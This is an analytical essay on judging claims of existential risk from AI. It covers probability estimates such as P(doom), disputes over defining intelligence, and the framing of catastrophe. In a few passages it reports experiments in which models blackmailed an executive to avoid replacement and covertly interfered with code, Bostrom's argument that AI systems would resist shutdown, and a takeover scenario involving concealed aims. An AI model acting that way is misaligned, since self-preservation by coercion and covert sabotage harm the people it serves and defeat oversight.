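# How to assess claims of existential risk from AI systems that have no agreed definition

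## What a claim of existential risk from AI asserts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads and their critics argue about how large this risk is, and many state their view as a probability. Their central terms have no agreed definition, and nothing comparable has happened before, so readers have to work out what event a probability refers to and what supports it before deciding how to respond.

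A widely read example comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers intend.) On 8 September 2026 he wrote on the social network X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

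Hubinger was answering Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had written that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, but he gave no percentage. News reports soon changed Hubinger's claim, sometimes by mixing it with Coxon's. The Canadian newspaper L'Express attributed the figure of 10% in ten years to Coxon. The Irish Times combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and reported a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which it attributed to a "whistleblower". The summary of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger did not state.

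### The system and the outcome

"AI" covers everything from spam filters to machines that nobody has built. Hubinger narrowed the term in a follow-up post, which appears in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same.

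Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match humans across most intellectual tasks. Neither term has an agreed definition that could be used to test whether a given machine qualifies. Fox Business reported that the head of the chip company Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model. If he is right, a prediction about "AGI" may concern a product that already exists, which is plainly not what Hubinger meant.

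AI may also become dangerous before it surpasses people at everything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that an AI need not match all human capabilities to become very dangerous and "just needs to surpass enough of them", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. On his view, a system could be very dangerous without ever meeting the definition of superintelligence, though nobody knows how many capabilities are enough.

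The computer scientist Cal Newport reads "AI" even more narrowly. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that Hubinger really means agents built on a large language model, in which an ordinary program prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and repeats. The worrying ones have hacking tools, few safety checks and days of unsupervised running time. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, and he wants companies to stop making them more powerful. This reading fits poorly with Hubinger's follow-up, which concerns what later systems might become. But Newport's doubt exposes a premise that Hubinger did not argue for, that today's methods lead to superintelligence.

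For Hubinger's fear to come true by 2036, somebody must first build a superintelligence, and it must then kill everyone, so the probability of that outcome depends on both steps. Someone who thinks the first step is 80% likely, and the second 13% likely if the first happens, arrives at a little over 10%. So does someone who gives 12% to the first and 90% to the second. The same overall figure can come from a person who expects superintelligence by 2036 and expects to survive it, or from one who thinks it unlikely by then but very likely to be fatal if built.

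Extinction seems a definite outcome, since it means that all humans die. It is the narrowest form of existential catastrophe, which also includes outcomes where survivors permanently lose control of their future. Extinction can therefore never be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole, but speakers do not always distinguish the two. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote of extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists that figure alongside estimates of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects people to lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment and says that "most people could die" as a result, which would not be extinction.

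The same probability can be attached to very different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites another 10% estimate, from a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. More than 270 experts gave that probability to AI causing over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody adds safeguards. A million deaths is about one in every 8,300 people alive, and the financial losses would meet the definition even if nobody died.

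### The path from one to the other

Hubinger's posts don't explain how software would kill more than eight billion people. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts mostly worry that people will either turn very capable AI into a weapon or lose control of it. In the first case, a human uses AI to kill. Two readers who agree on every fact could still state different probabilities if only one of them counts that case as a risk from AI.

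Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* includes specific scenarios. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a superintelligent system tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that it might create its own organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has a doctorate in microbiology, thought this made the task sound far too easy. He said that making a pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced step ruins the result. He added that instructions for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but the weapons stay rare because regulators and police control the supply chains. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute,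 made a similar point about nuclear facilities, which are not connected to the public internet.

Soares replies that the details hardly matter, because an AI that kept improving itself would find methods no human has thought of. Ruling out the methods people can think of would therefore do little to refute the claim. This argument has some merit, since anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without being able to name the moves. But people are confident about chess because they have seen many games played under fixed rules, and nobody has watched a superintelligence contend with laboratories, supply chains and police. The argument defends the claim against a critic who rules out scenarios one at a time, but it gives no reason to put the risk at 10% rather than 1% or 60%.

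Khlaaf's deeper objection is that a scientific claim must be open to disproof, and a claim of danger by unimaginable means is not. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, goes further in the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls such predictions "prophecies" because they all contain critical assumptions that nobody can test. This is too strong if he means that no part of the path to extinction can be tested. Researchers can measure how much AI helps someone make a virus, or how much of its own development it carries out. They cannot test the final step, from a very capable system to the death of everyone.

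### The probability and the deadline

"Could" by itself commits Hubinger to almost nothing, since anything with a probability above zero could happen. The substance of the claim is ">10%", a lower bound that both 11% and 95% satisfy. Headlines that reported "10%" made the estimate look more exact than it was.

The word "probability" can mean a frequency or a credence. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued in October 2026), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, illustrates the first with an insurer who estimates how likely a driver is to crash by counting the crashes among similar drivers. A credence is a degree of belief that a person expresses as a probability. Hubinger's "I personally think" shows that his figure is a credence, and it could hardly be a frequency, since there are no earlier extinctions by AI to count.

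The software engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that such percentages mislead the public, who hear a number from a specialist and assume that it rests on data or a model. He grants that credences help people compare and revise their beliefs. Some insiders agree that there is no such data or model. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Amodei now declines to give a percentage and told CNN that his earlier ones were a simplified way to convey that the danger is real, according to Arab48's *أمودي يرفض اختزال مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي في نسبة مئوية ثابتة*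 (2026).

Uncertainty can also differ in its source. If someone draws a ball blind from an urn of ten red balls and ninety white ones, the chance of red is 10%, and studying the urn further will not change it. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. Now suppose there are ten sealed urns, one full of red balls and nine full of white, and they have picked one at random to draw from. The chance of red is again 10%, but the only uncertainty left is about which urn they have. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. If they draw ten times, putting the ball back each time, the chance of getting at least one red ball is about 65% with the mixed urn but still 10% with the sealed one. Looking inside the sealed urn once would show whether its balls are red or white.

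Much of Hubinger's 10% reflects missing knowledge rather than chance. The next decade's alignment methods will either work on a superintelligence or not, and nobody can check yet. According to Axios, people inside AI labs can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The outsiders are partly right, because anyone who really holds a credence of 10% should take the danger seriously, whatever kind of uncertainty lies behind it. The kind of uncertainty affects how quickly the figure may change. Here, good evidence could push it close to zero or far above 10%.

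The claims also have different deadlines. Hubinger's runs to September 2036, Coxon's to about 2030, and Marks wrote of "the next few years". If the danger were spread evenly over time, a 10% chance in ten years would come to roughly 4% by the end of 2030, so the version in The Irish Times more than doubles the risk for those years. (The even spread is only for comparison, since Hubinger's danger depends on when superintelligence arrives.) The deadline also matters when comparing Hinton's figures. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports that he earlier gave 10–20% over three decades, which on an even spread is about 3.5–7% per decade. His recent figure of 10% within ten years is therefore higher than his whole earlier range, although it matches the bottom of that range if the deadlines are ignored.

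Hubinger's forecast is hard to check even though it has a deadline. If humanity is alive and well in 2036, he can fairly say that his figure allowed for that outcome, and nobody would be left to check the forecast after an extinction.

### The speaker and the call to act

Hubinger's estimate gets attention because of his job, but Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* makes clear that it is his own and that Anthropic has not officially assigned any such probability to extinction. He uses "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I" when giving the number.

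People disagree about how much credibility a job at an AI company lends to a claim of existential risk. The reporters at Axios think it reckless to ignore employees who see models before the public does. Gold answers that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI, so there is nothing for him to be an expert in. Others suspect a commercial motive. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Goedecke points out in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in the field have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, long before either company had shares to sell. That is a good answer to the charge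 of insincerity, but it doesn't show that their claims are true.

Hubinger asked for nothing in his post, but few people who read that a product may kill them will treat it as only a report of someone's beliefs. Coxon explicitly urged researchers in the laboratories to call for different conditions, and wrote that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

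People usually decide how to act on a probability by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 830 million lives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance is an expected loss of 83,000. The formula treats a guess the same as a measured frequency, so it matters a great deal whether the guess is good enough to use.

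Even if people agreed that the risk was 10%, they could not choose a policy without knowing how much it would lower the risk and what its drawbacks would be. A ban that lowered the probability from 10% to 9% would save 83 million lives in expectation, but one that only let a more careless developer take the lead might save none, or make things worse. According to Coxon, Anthropic continues to compete because it fears such a developer.

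### "P(doom)" and the dispute over it

Figures like Hubinger's are commonly called P(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term seems to date from May 2009, when a programmer named Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later popularized it, according to L'Express. For years it was shorthand among people who already knew each other's assumptions, which may be why nobody specified the outcome or the deadline.

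The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and other prominent scientists began to warn the public. Journalists collected the numbers, and survey researchers who asked for them got very different answers. The posts of September 2026 then reached people who had never heard of the term. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's alone had drawn over 150 million views within two days.

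The central dispute is whether anyone should state such numbers, which depends on how useful a credence is to other people when no track record or tested model supports it. Some hold that a rough number is still better than a vague word. In a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, the economist Tim Harford describes the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. Tetlock found that experts who warn of a crisis "soon" are rarely held to account, and he wants forecasters to define the event and set a date. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome numbers in forecasting generally but consider those for existential risk from AI far too unreliable to guide policy. They also consider them misleading, because people assume that a number comes from a sound method. Harford instead recommends scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures that planners can use without knowing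 how probable each one is. Xing wants lawmakers to have a chain of physical evidence, with measurable consequences, before they act.

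## Whether the argument needs a definition of intelligence

Some critics think Evan Hubinger's warning about superintelligence fails because intelligence is not a single thing that a machine could have more of. If they are right, "far more intelligent than us" has no clear meaning, so nothing about human survival could follow from it, and there is little point in arguing over probabilities.

The best known of these critics is Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard University. In the autumn of 2026 he argued about this with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and had challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined the debate, calling such events a spectator sport, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander replied with his own open letter before the end of September. In November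 Pinker answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he noted that Alexander puts the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three.

Their disagreement goes back to 2022, when both took part in an email exchange about GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by the model's abilities, while Pinker was more impressed by its blunders.

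### The case against a single quantity

In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that people who fear AI treat intelligence as "a quantity of power". He says they draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, then extend it to omniscience. Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued much the same in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He wrote that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, so even animal minds can't be ranked on a single scale with ours at the top.

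The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had already named the objection "the argument from wooly definitions" in a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He pointed out that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of how people behave, a command of language or a knack for correct predictions. He argued that people who can define it only by pointing to themselves do not know whether it can be maximized. In human intelligence, more of one ability might mean less of another.

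Experts disagree about how to define intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70-odd definitions, no two quite the same. This disagreement proves little by itself, because people could tell hot from cold long before physicists knew what heat was.

The essayist Mike Brock makes a version of the objection that does not depend on the disagreement. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in Notes from the Circus, he borrows a distinction from Joel Michell, who studies the theory of psychological measurement. Amounts of a quantity can be added to make larger amounts, as two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres. Nobody has shown that intelligence has this structure. An IQ score shows only how far someone is from the average of a reference group, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. The Mohs scale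 of hardness similarly ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum and diamond are one step apart at the top of the scale, but diamond is about four times as hard.

Some well-known forecasts do assume that intelligence is a quantity. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, raising spending from $10 million to $100 million adds as much intelligence as raising it from $100 million to $1 billion, which makes sense only if intelligence can be measured in equal units. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. He then extended the line to AGI by 2027, though if Brock is right, nobody knows whether there is such a line.

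Legg and Hutter made the most careful attempt to supply one. They scored an agent by how much reward it would collect in every environment that a computer could simulate, and gave simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that nobody can compute the total. A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it.

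Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. One agent collects full reward in the maze and nothing in the game, and a second agent does the reverse. On a computer that needs 2 bits to describe the maze and 5 to describe the game, the maze-solver scores 2^(−2), or 0.25, and the card player scores 2^(−5), or about 0.03. A computer that swaps the description lengths also swaps the scores, so the card player counts as more intelligent. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a suitable choice of computer can give an agent that does nothing a score near the top of the scale.

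Only a contrived computer produces a result that absurd, so a defender could insist on using an ordinary one. Brock answers that the theory provides no principled way to choose. This seems right, and it counts heavily against anyone who claims to have measured intelligence in equal units. But it is a much weaker objection to ranking intelligence. Diamond scratches every other mineral on the Mohs scale, and someone who wants to cut glass does not need to know how much harder it is. Likewise, superintelligence is defined as a machine that beats the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and that comparison does not require a unit of intelligence.

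### Supersized machines

On 1 April 2017, a group of AI researchers and philosophers published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of the objection (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). It offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. In one, they argue that "human-level largeness" has no meaning because it could refer to height, volume or weight, or perhaps to the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. They reason that any future machine will surely be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others, so predictions of larger machines are too ill-defined even to be wrong. They acknowledge in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed humans in narrow dimensions.

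Alexander used the parody against Pinker, arguing that words are ambiguous in close cases but still useful in extreme ones. Whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one depends on what the speaker means by "bigger", but nobody needs the word clarified to know that a cruise ship is bigger than either.

"More intelligent" has a clear sense when a machine outscores a person on every ability. Suppose a person scores 60 for reasoning, 70 for persuasion and 80 for planning experiments, and a machine scores 90, 95 and 85. The machine has the higher average however much weight each ability gets. Now suppose a different machine scores 99, 99 and 40. With equal weights, it beats the person by 79 to 70. If planning experiments counts for 80% of the total and the others for 10% each, it loses by 52 to 77. Whether this second machine is more intelligent than the person depends on weights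 that nobody has agreed on.

Alexander accepts that present systems are better at some subjects than others, but he expects a machine that keeps improving at everything to eventually overtake people even at its weakest subjects. In 2022, when GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others, he predicted that later models would answer correctly, and they did. In his letter, he says that Pinker doubted such progress at each stage. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026).

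This record weakens Pinker's credibility as a forecaster more than his argument that improvement at many tasks is not the growth of one thing. Alexander responds to that argument with a statistical pattern: people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarize in a common factor called *g*. He reports that researchers have found similar factors in rats, primates and birds, and suggests that these factors may largely reflect the number of neurons.

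For AI he cites *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They took the scores of about a hundred publicly available language models on standard tests, including tests of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and programming, and looked for the weighted combination of scores that captured the most variation between models. A single combination accounted for about 80% of the variance. If a test shares 80% of its variance with this common factor, its correlation with the factor is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89, so you could predict a model's score on that test fairly well from its overall standing.

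Alexander describes this as a finding about "any benchmark", which is too broad, because it covers only the tests the researchers included and models that existed by 2024. It also doesn't show what causes the pattern. The psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues showed in 2006 that abilities can become correlated without any general intelligence if each helps the others to develop. Notes from the Circus uses their result against *g* in humans, and something similar may hold for AI. Companies train their larger models on more text of every kind, so scores for poetry and arithmetic could rise together even if a model uses quite different mechanisms for each.

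Alexander's argument hardly depends on which explanation is correct. If the abilities rise together, the next model will probably be better at most of them, whether or not they have a common source. He grants that progress will level off at some point and says that nobody has a compelling argument for any particular point, including one just below human level. That is fair, but it also applies to a point far above human level in every field.

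### From higher scores to power over people

A cruise ship is larger than a person on every measure, but it is no threat to someone standing on a hill. The parody shows that "larger" can be meaningful without showing what large things can do. Similarly, Alexander's letter gives good reason to think that a future model could be more intelligent than people in a clear sense. But the argument for extinction depends on that model defeating people who are trying to stop it, and none of the tests behind the common factor measures the ability to do that.

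Intelligence often achieves little on its own. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

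History also supports Pinker's point about experiments. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the government and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft crashed in 1903. The Wrights succeeded by constant correction. Even where more thinking helps, its returns may diminish. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Hanania came to doubt the case for doom partly because of diminishing returns, as he explains in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

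These examples show that a clever machine would need materials, time and other people's labour, but not that it would be unable to get them. The physicists at Los Alamos had no uranium plants of their own, but they had a government that was willing to build some. A machine would have to find a similar backer, or else buy, steal or trick its way to what it lacked, so the risk depends heavily on how good it is at those particular things. The need for experiments would slow it down and give people more time to notice, though they might not.

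Two examples from Idle Words show that greater intelligence doesn't guarantee success, and that bodies, numbers and persistence also matter. Stephen Hawking could not have got his cat into a carrier, and in the 1930s the Australian army used machine guns against emus and lost. Both examples prove less than they seem to. Plenty of owners get their cats into carriers, because they have hands and the patience to try again. The emus survived a small campaign that the government soon gave up, not a determined effort by a whole society.

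According to IT之家, Pinker also thinks that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual answer, arguing that a machine needs no such drive. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so a system that doesn't aim to dominate might still resist shutdown. Brock takes this argument seriously in Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, but he notes that it assumes a system that already pursues a goal. The argument does not establish that any particular model has a stable goal or could overcome every attempt to restrain it, and a high score for general intelligence would not establish either of those things.

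### Naming the capacities instead

One way to avoid the disputed word is to state what the machine would have to be able to do. "AI 2027" is a scenario that Alexander wrote with the AI Futures Project and that Pinker quotes as an example of doom. In it, a superintelligent system waits until people believe it is safe, covers prairies and icecaps with factories, releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Without the word "superintelligent", the scenario still requires a system that can hide its aims for years, run heavy industry, design and make pathogens, and command drones. A reader can look for evidence on each of these abilities separately. Eric Xing's doubts about how hard it is to make a pathogen, for example, apply specifically to the third.

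The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this more systematically in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He asks about systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give their performer significant power in today's world. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
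- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain by acquiring and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A chess program has none of the three properties in Carlsmith's sense, because excellence at chess gives nobody much power and the program models only the board. A language model that only answers questions about military history might have some of the knowledge that strategic awareness requires without making any plans. These distinctions are hard to draw using only the word "intelligent".

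The conditions are also vague, since "significant power" and "reasonable accuracy" are matters of degree. But this vagueness is less of a problem, because researchers can study planning or persuasion without first agreeing on what intelligence is. The conditions don't establish that a system would have harmful goals or would win a conflict with humans. Carlsmith argues for those claims separately and gives each a probability.

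In June 2025 Anthropic placed models in fictional companies and let them discover that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Some used this to blackmail him without being told to. This is evidence that a model can connect a fact about a person with a way of staying in operation, which is part of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use. Notes from the Circus reports that the researchers deliberately made the models choose between failure and harm, and were unsure whether self-preservation explained the result. A follow-up in July 2026 found models covertly interfering with code, again in simulations.

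Other people keep the word "intelligence" but tie it to one capacity. Bostrom uses it roughly for instrumental reasoning, meaning skill at finding means to an end. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests, proposes skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little practice and built-in knowledge a system needs to learn something new. He thinks performance at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a system may owe it to enormous amounts of practice or to knowledge that its designers built in.

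The two definitions can rank the same machines in opposite orders, so readers can't tell from a warning about "more intelligent" machines which ones to watch. Suppose one system has seen millions of negotiations and always gets its price, but would need millions of examples to learn anything else. Another has never negotiated but can pick up an unfamiliar game in ten minutes. Judged on negotiation, the first is more intelligent by Bostrom's definition and the second by Chollet's. The first would be the more dangerous opponent for the next few weeks, but the second might be more dangerous over several years if somebody gave it the chance to practise.

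### Two tests, applied to the gorilla argument

The best-known short argument for the danger compares people to gorillas. In a 2015 interview with the American broadcaster NPR, Bostrom said that humans owe their power over other animals to intelligence, and that machines which exceeded human intelligence could therefore be very powerful relative to us. The fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do, and ours might come to depend on machines. Written out in steps, with the conclusion in the stronger form that many people take from it, the argument runs:

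1. Humans have power over gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI will one day be far more intelligent than humans.
3. Whatever is far more intelligent has power over whatever is less so.
4. AI will therefore have power over humans.

A reader can check such an argument without defining intelligence, by asking whether the word keeps the same meaning throughout. People often support the second step with test scores, so suppose that "intelligent" means doing well on the tests that companies give to AI models. The second step then looks plausible, but the first looks odd, because doing well on tests does not explain how people took forests from gorillas. One person without equipment would be in serious trouble against an adult gorilla. The farmers, loggers and hunters who took the forests had language, inherited tools and the help of many others.

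Suppose instead that "intelligent" means having whatever gave humans the upper hand, including language, cooperation and knowledge built up over thousands of years. The first step is then true almost by definition, but the second becomes a bold claim that test scores alone cannot support. The argument sounds convincing because a listener can accept each step using a different meaning of "intelligent". Someone who wants to repair it has to give evidence that high scores lead to the wider kind of ability. That may well be possible, since a model that reads and writes can draw on the same stock of knowledge. But the link between high scores and the wider ability is a separate claim about the world, which the comparison with gorillas does not support.

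A second test comes from the philosophy of vagueness. No exact height separates tall men from the rest, and reasonable people might draw the line anywhere between, say, 180 and 190 centimetres. A man of two metres is tall wherever they draw it, but whether a man of 185 centimetres is tall depends on the line chosen. Philosophers such as Kit Fine have proposed an approach called supervaluation, in which a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and neither if the results differ. Alexander's cruise ship passes this test easily, because it is bigger than a person on every acceptable measure of size.

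To test the gorilla argument, one picks a precise sense of "intelligent", uses it in every step and checks whether the conclusion still follows. The table shows this test for five senses, including OpenAI's charter definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| Sense of "more intelligent" | Does it explain our power over gorillas? | Would a machine far ahead of us in this sense have power over us? |
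|---|---|---|
| Higher scores on standard AI tests | Hardly | Not without access to the world and something to pursue there |
| Better at most economically valuable work | Partly, since farming and logging are work | Perhaps, if people handed over most work and could not take it back |
| Learns new skills from less experience (Chollet) | In large part, together with cooperation | Only if it had the chance to learn the skills that matter |
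| Better at finding means to its ends (Bostrom) | In large part, together with numbers and tools | Probably, if it had the means and its ends conflicted with ours |
| Meets Carlsmith's three conditions | Yes, since humans meet them and gorillas do not | Perhaps, depending on its goals and on how people respond |

The conclusion that AI *will* have power over us fails on the first sense and needs extra assumptions on all the others, so it does not pass. Bostrom's more careful claim, that very intelligent machines *could* be very powerful, holds on most of the senses in the table and is a reasonable thing to worry about. It also commits the speaker to far less, as "could" did in Hubinger's post.

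Bostrom's sense of intelligence comes closest to supporting the strong conclusion, but it moves all the difficulty from the third step to the second. A machine that is better than all of humanity at finding means to any end, including ends that people resist, would get its way, so the third step becomes trivial. The second step then requires showing that such a machine is possible and that people will build it. The choice of definition can make either step easy, but no definition in the table makes both easy.

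A defender of the argument could also rig this test by admitting only the senses on which the argument works, and a critic could rig it by adding silly ones until nothing passed. To keep the test fair, assessors should fix the list of senses before looking at the results, and include only senses that agree on clear cases, such as that humans are more intelligent than ants. If the argument still fails, the word "intelligent" is not enough to support it, and the speaker should say which sense is meant and argue for each step in that sense. The conclusion may still be true. Robbins (2026) makes the same demand of Alexander ("Smarter at what?") in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire on the exchange.

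### A passed test and an unsettled concept

In September 2026 AI researchers had the chance to find out whether a good enough test would end these arguments. The test was ARC-AGI-3, the latest of those that grew out of Chollet's definition. It places a system in a series of small games without instructions, so the system has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best AI models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

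On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did not share the Nvidia chief's view that AGI had arrived, and the foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

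Both scores are correct, but part of the dispute is over whether the thing being tested is the model or the finished product. Someone who thinks intelligence belongs to the model will prefer the lower score, since it comes from the harness that treats every company's model alike. Someone who cares what a finished product can do may reasonably prefer the higher one, because nobody uses a model without software around it.

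The larger disagreement would remain even if both scores were 100%. An operational definition states the observation that decides whether a term applies. If people had accepted ARC-AGI-3 as the operational definition of AGI, a high enough score would have settled whether a system qualified, but not even the foundation treats it that way. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at most economically valuable work, which small games do not measure. The company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to Notes from the Circus. That definition is easy to apply, but a company could earn the money from a product that nobody would call intelligent, and a machine could be extremely dangerous without earning anything.

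Astra's result, a jump from under 1% to at least 62.7% in six months, is strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at working out unfamiliar games, and it weakens the old complaint that they only repeat what they have seen. It is weaker evidence about Carlsmith's conditions. The games require planning, but a system playing them has no power over anyone and faces nobody trying to stop it. Calling Astra AGI would not change what it could do against people who resisted it.

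## How the wording of the question changes the estimate

A person can honestly give several different estimates of "the risk from AI" on the same day if the question is worded differently each time. The estimate depends on which outcomes count as a catastrophe and on seemingly minor details, such as whether a form asks for a percentage or for odds.

### Which outcomes count

*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), explains why human extinction is not an adequate definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. A permanent world dictatorship, or a war from which civilisation never recovers, might be about as bad as extinction even though people would survive.

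Greaves therefore considers definitions that measure the loss. On the one she leans towards, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. In its basic form, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α · (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here V is the value of the future, and E[V] is its expected value. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, which sets the scale. α is the fraction of expected value that must be lost, and Greaves thinks either 90% or 50% would be reasonable. The version she prefers counts only what C causes, not what C is merely evidence for.

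An estimate can depend heavily on α, the share of the future's expected value that must be lost for an outcome to count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the expected value of the future is 100 and the value of extinction is 0. Someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI systems will end up running the world and keep people comfortable but powerless, and she rates that future at 30. It would lose 70% of the expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Her P(doom) is therefore 20 percentage points higher with the lower α, although she expects the same things to happen.

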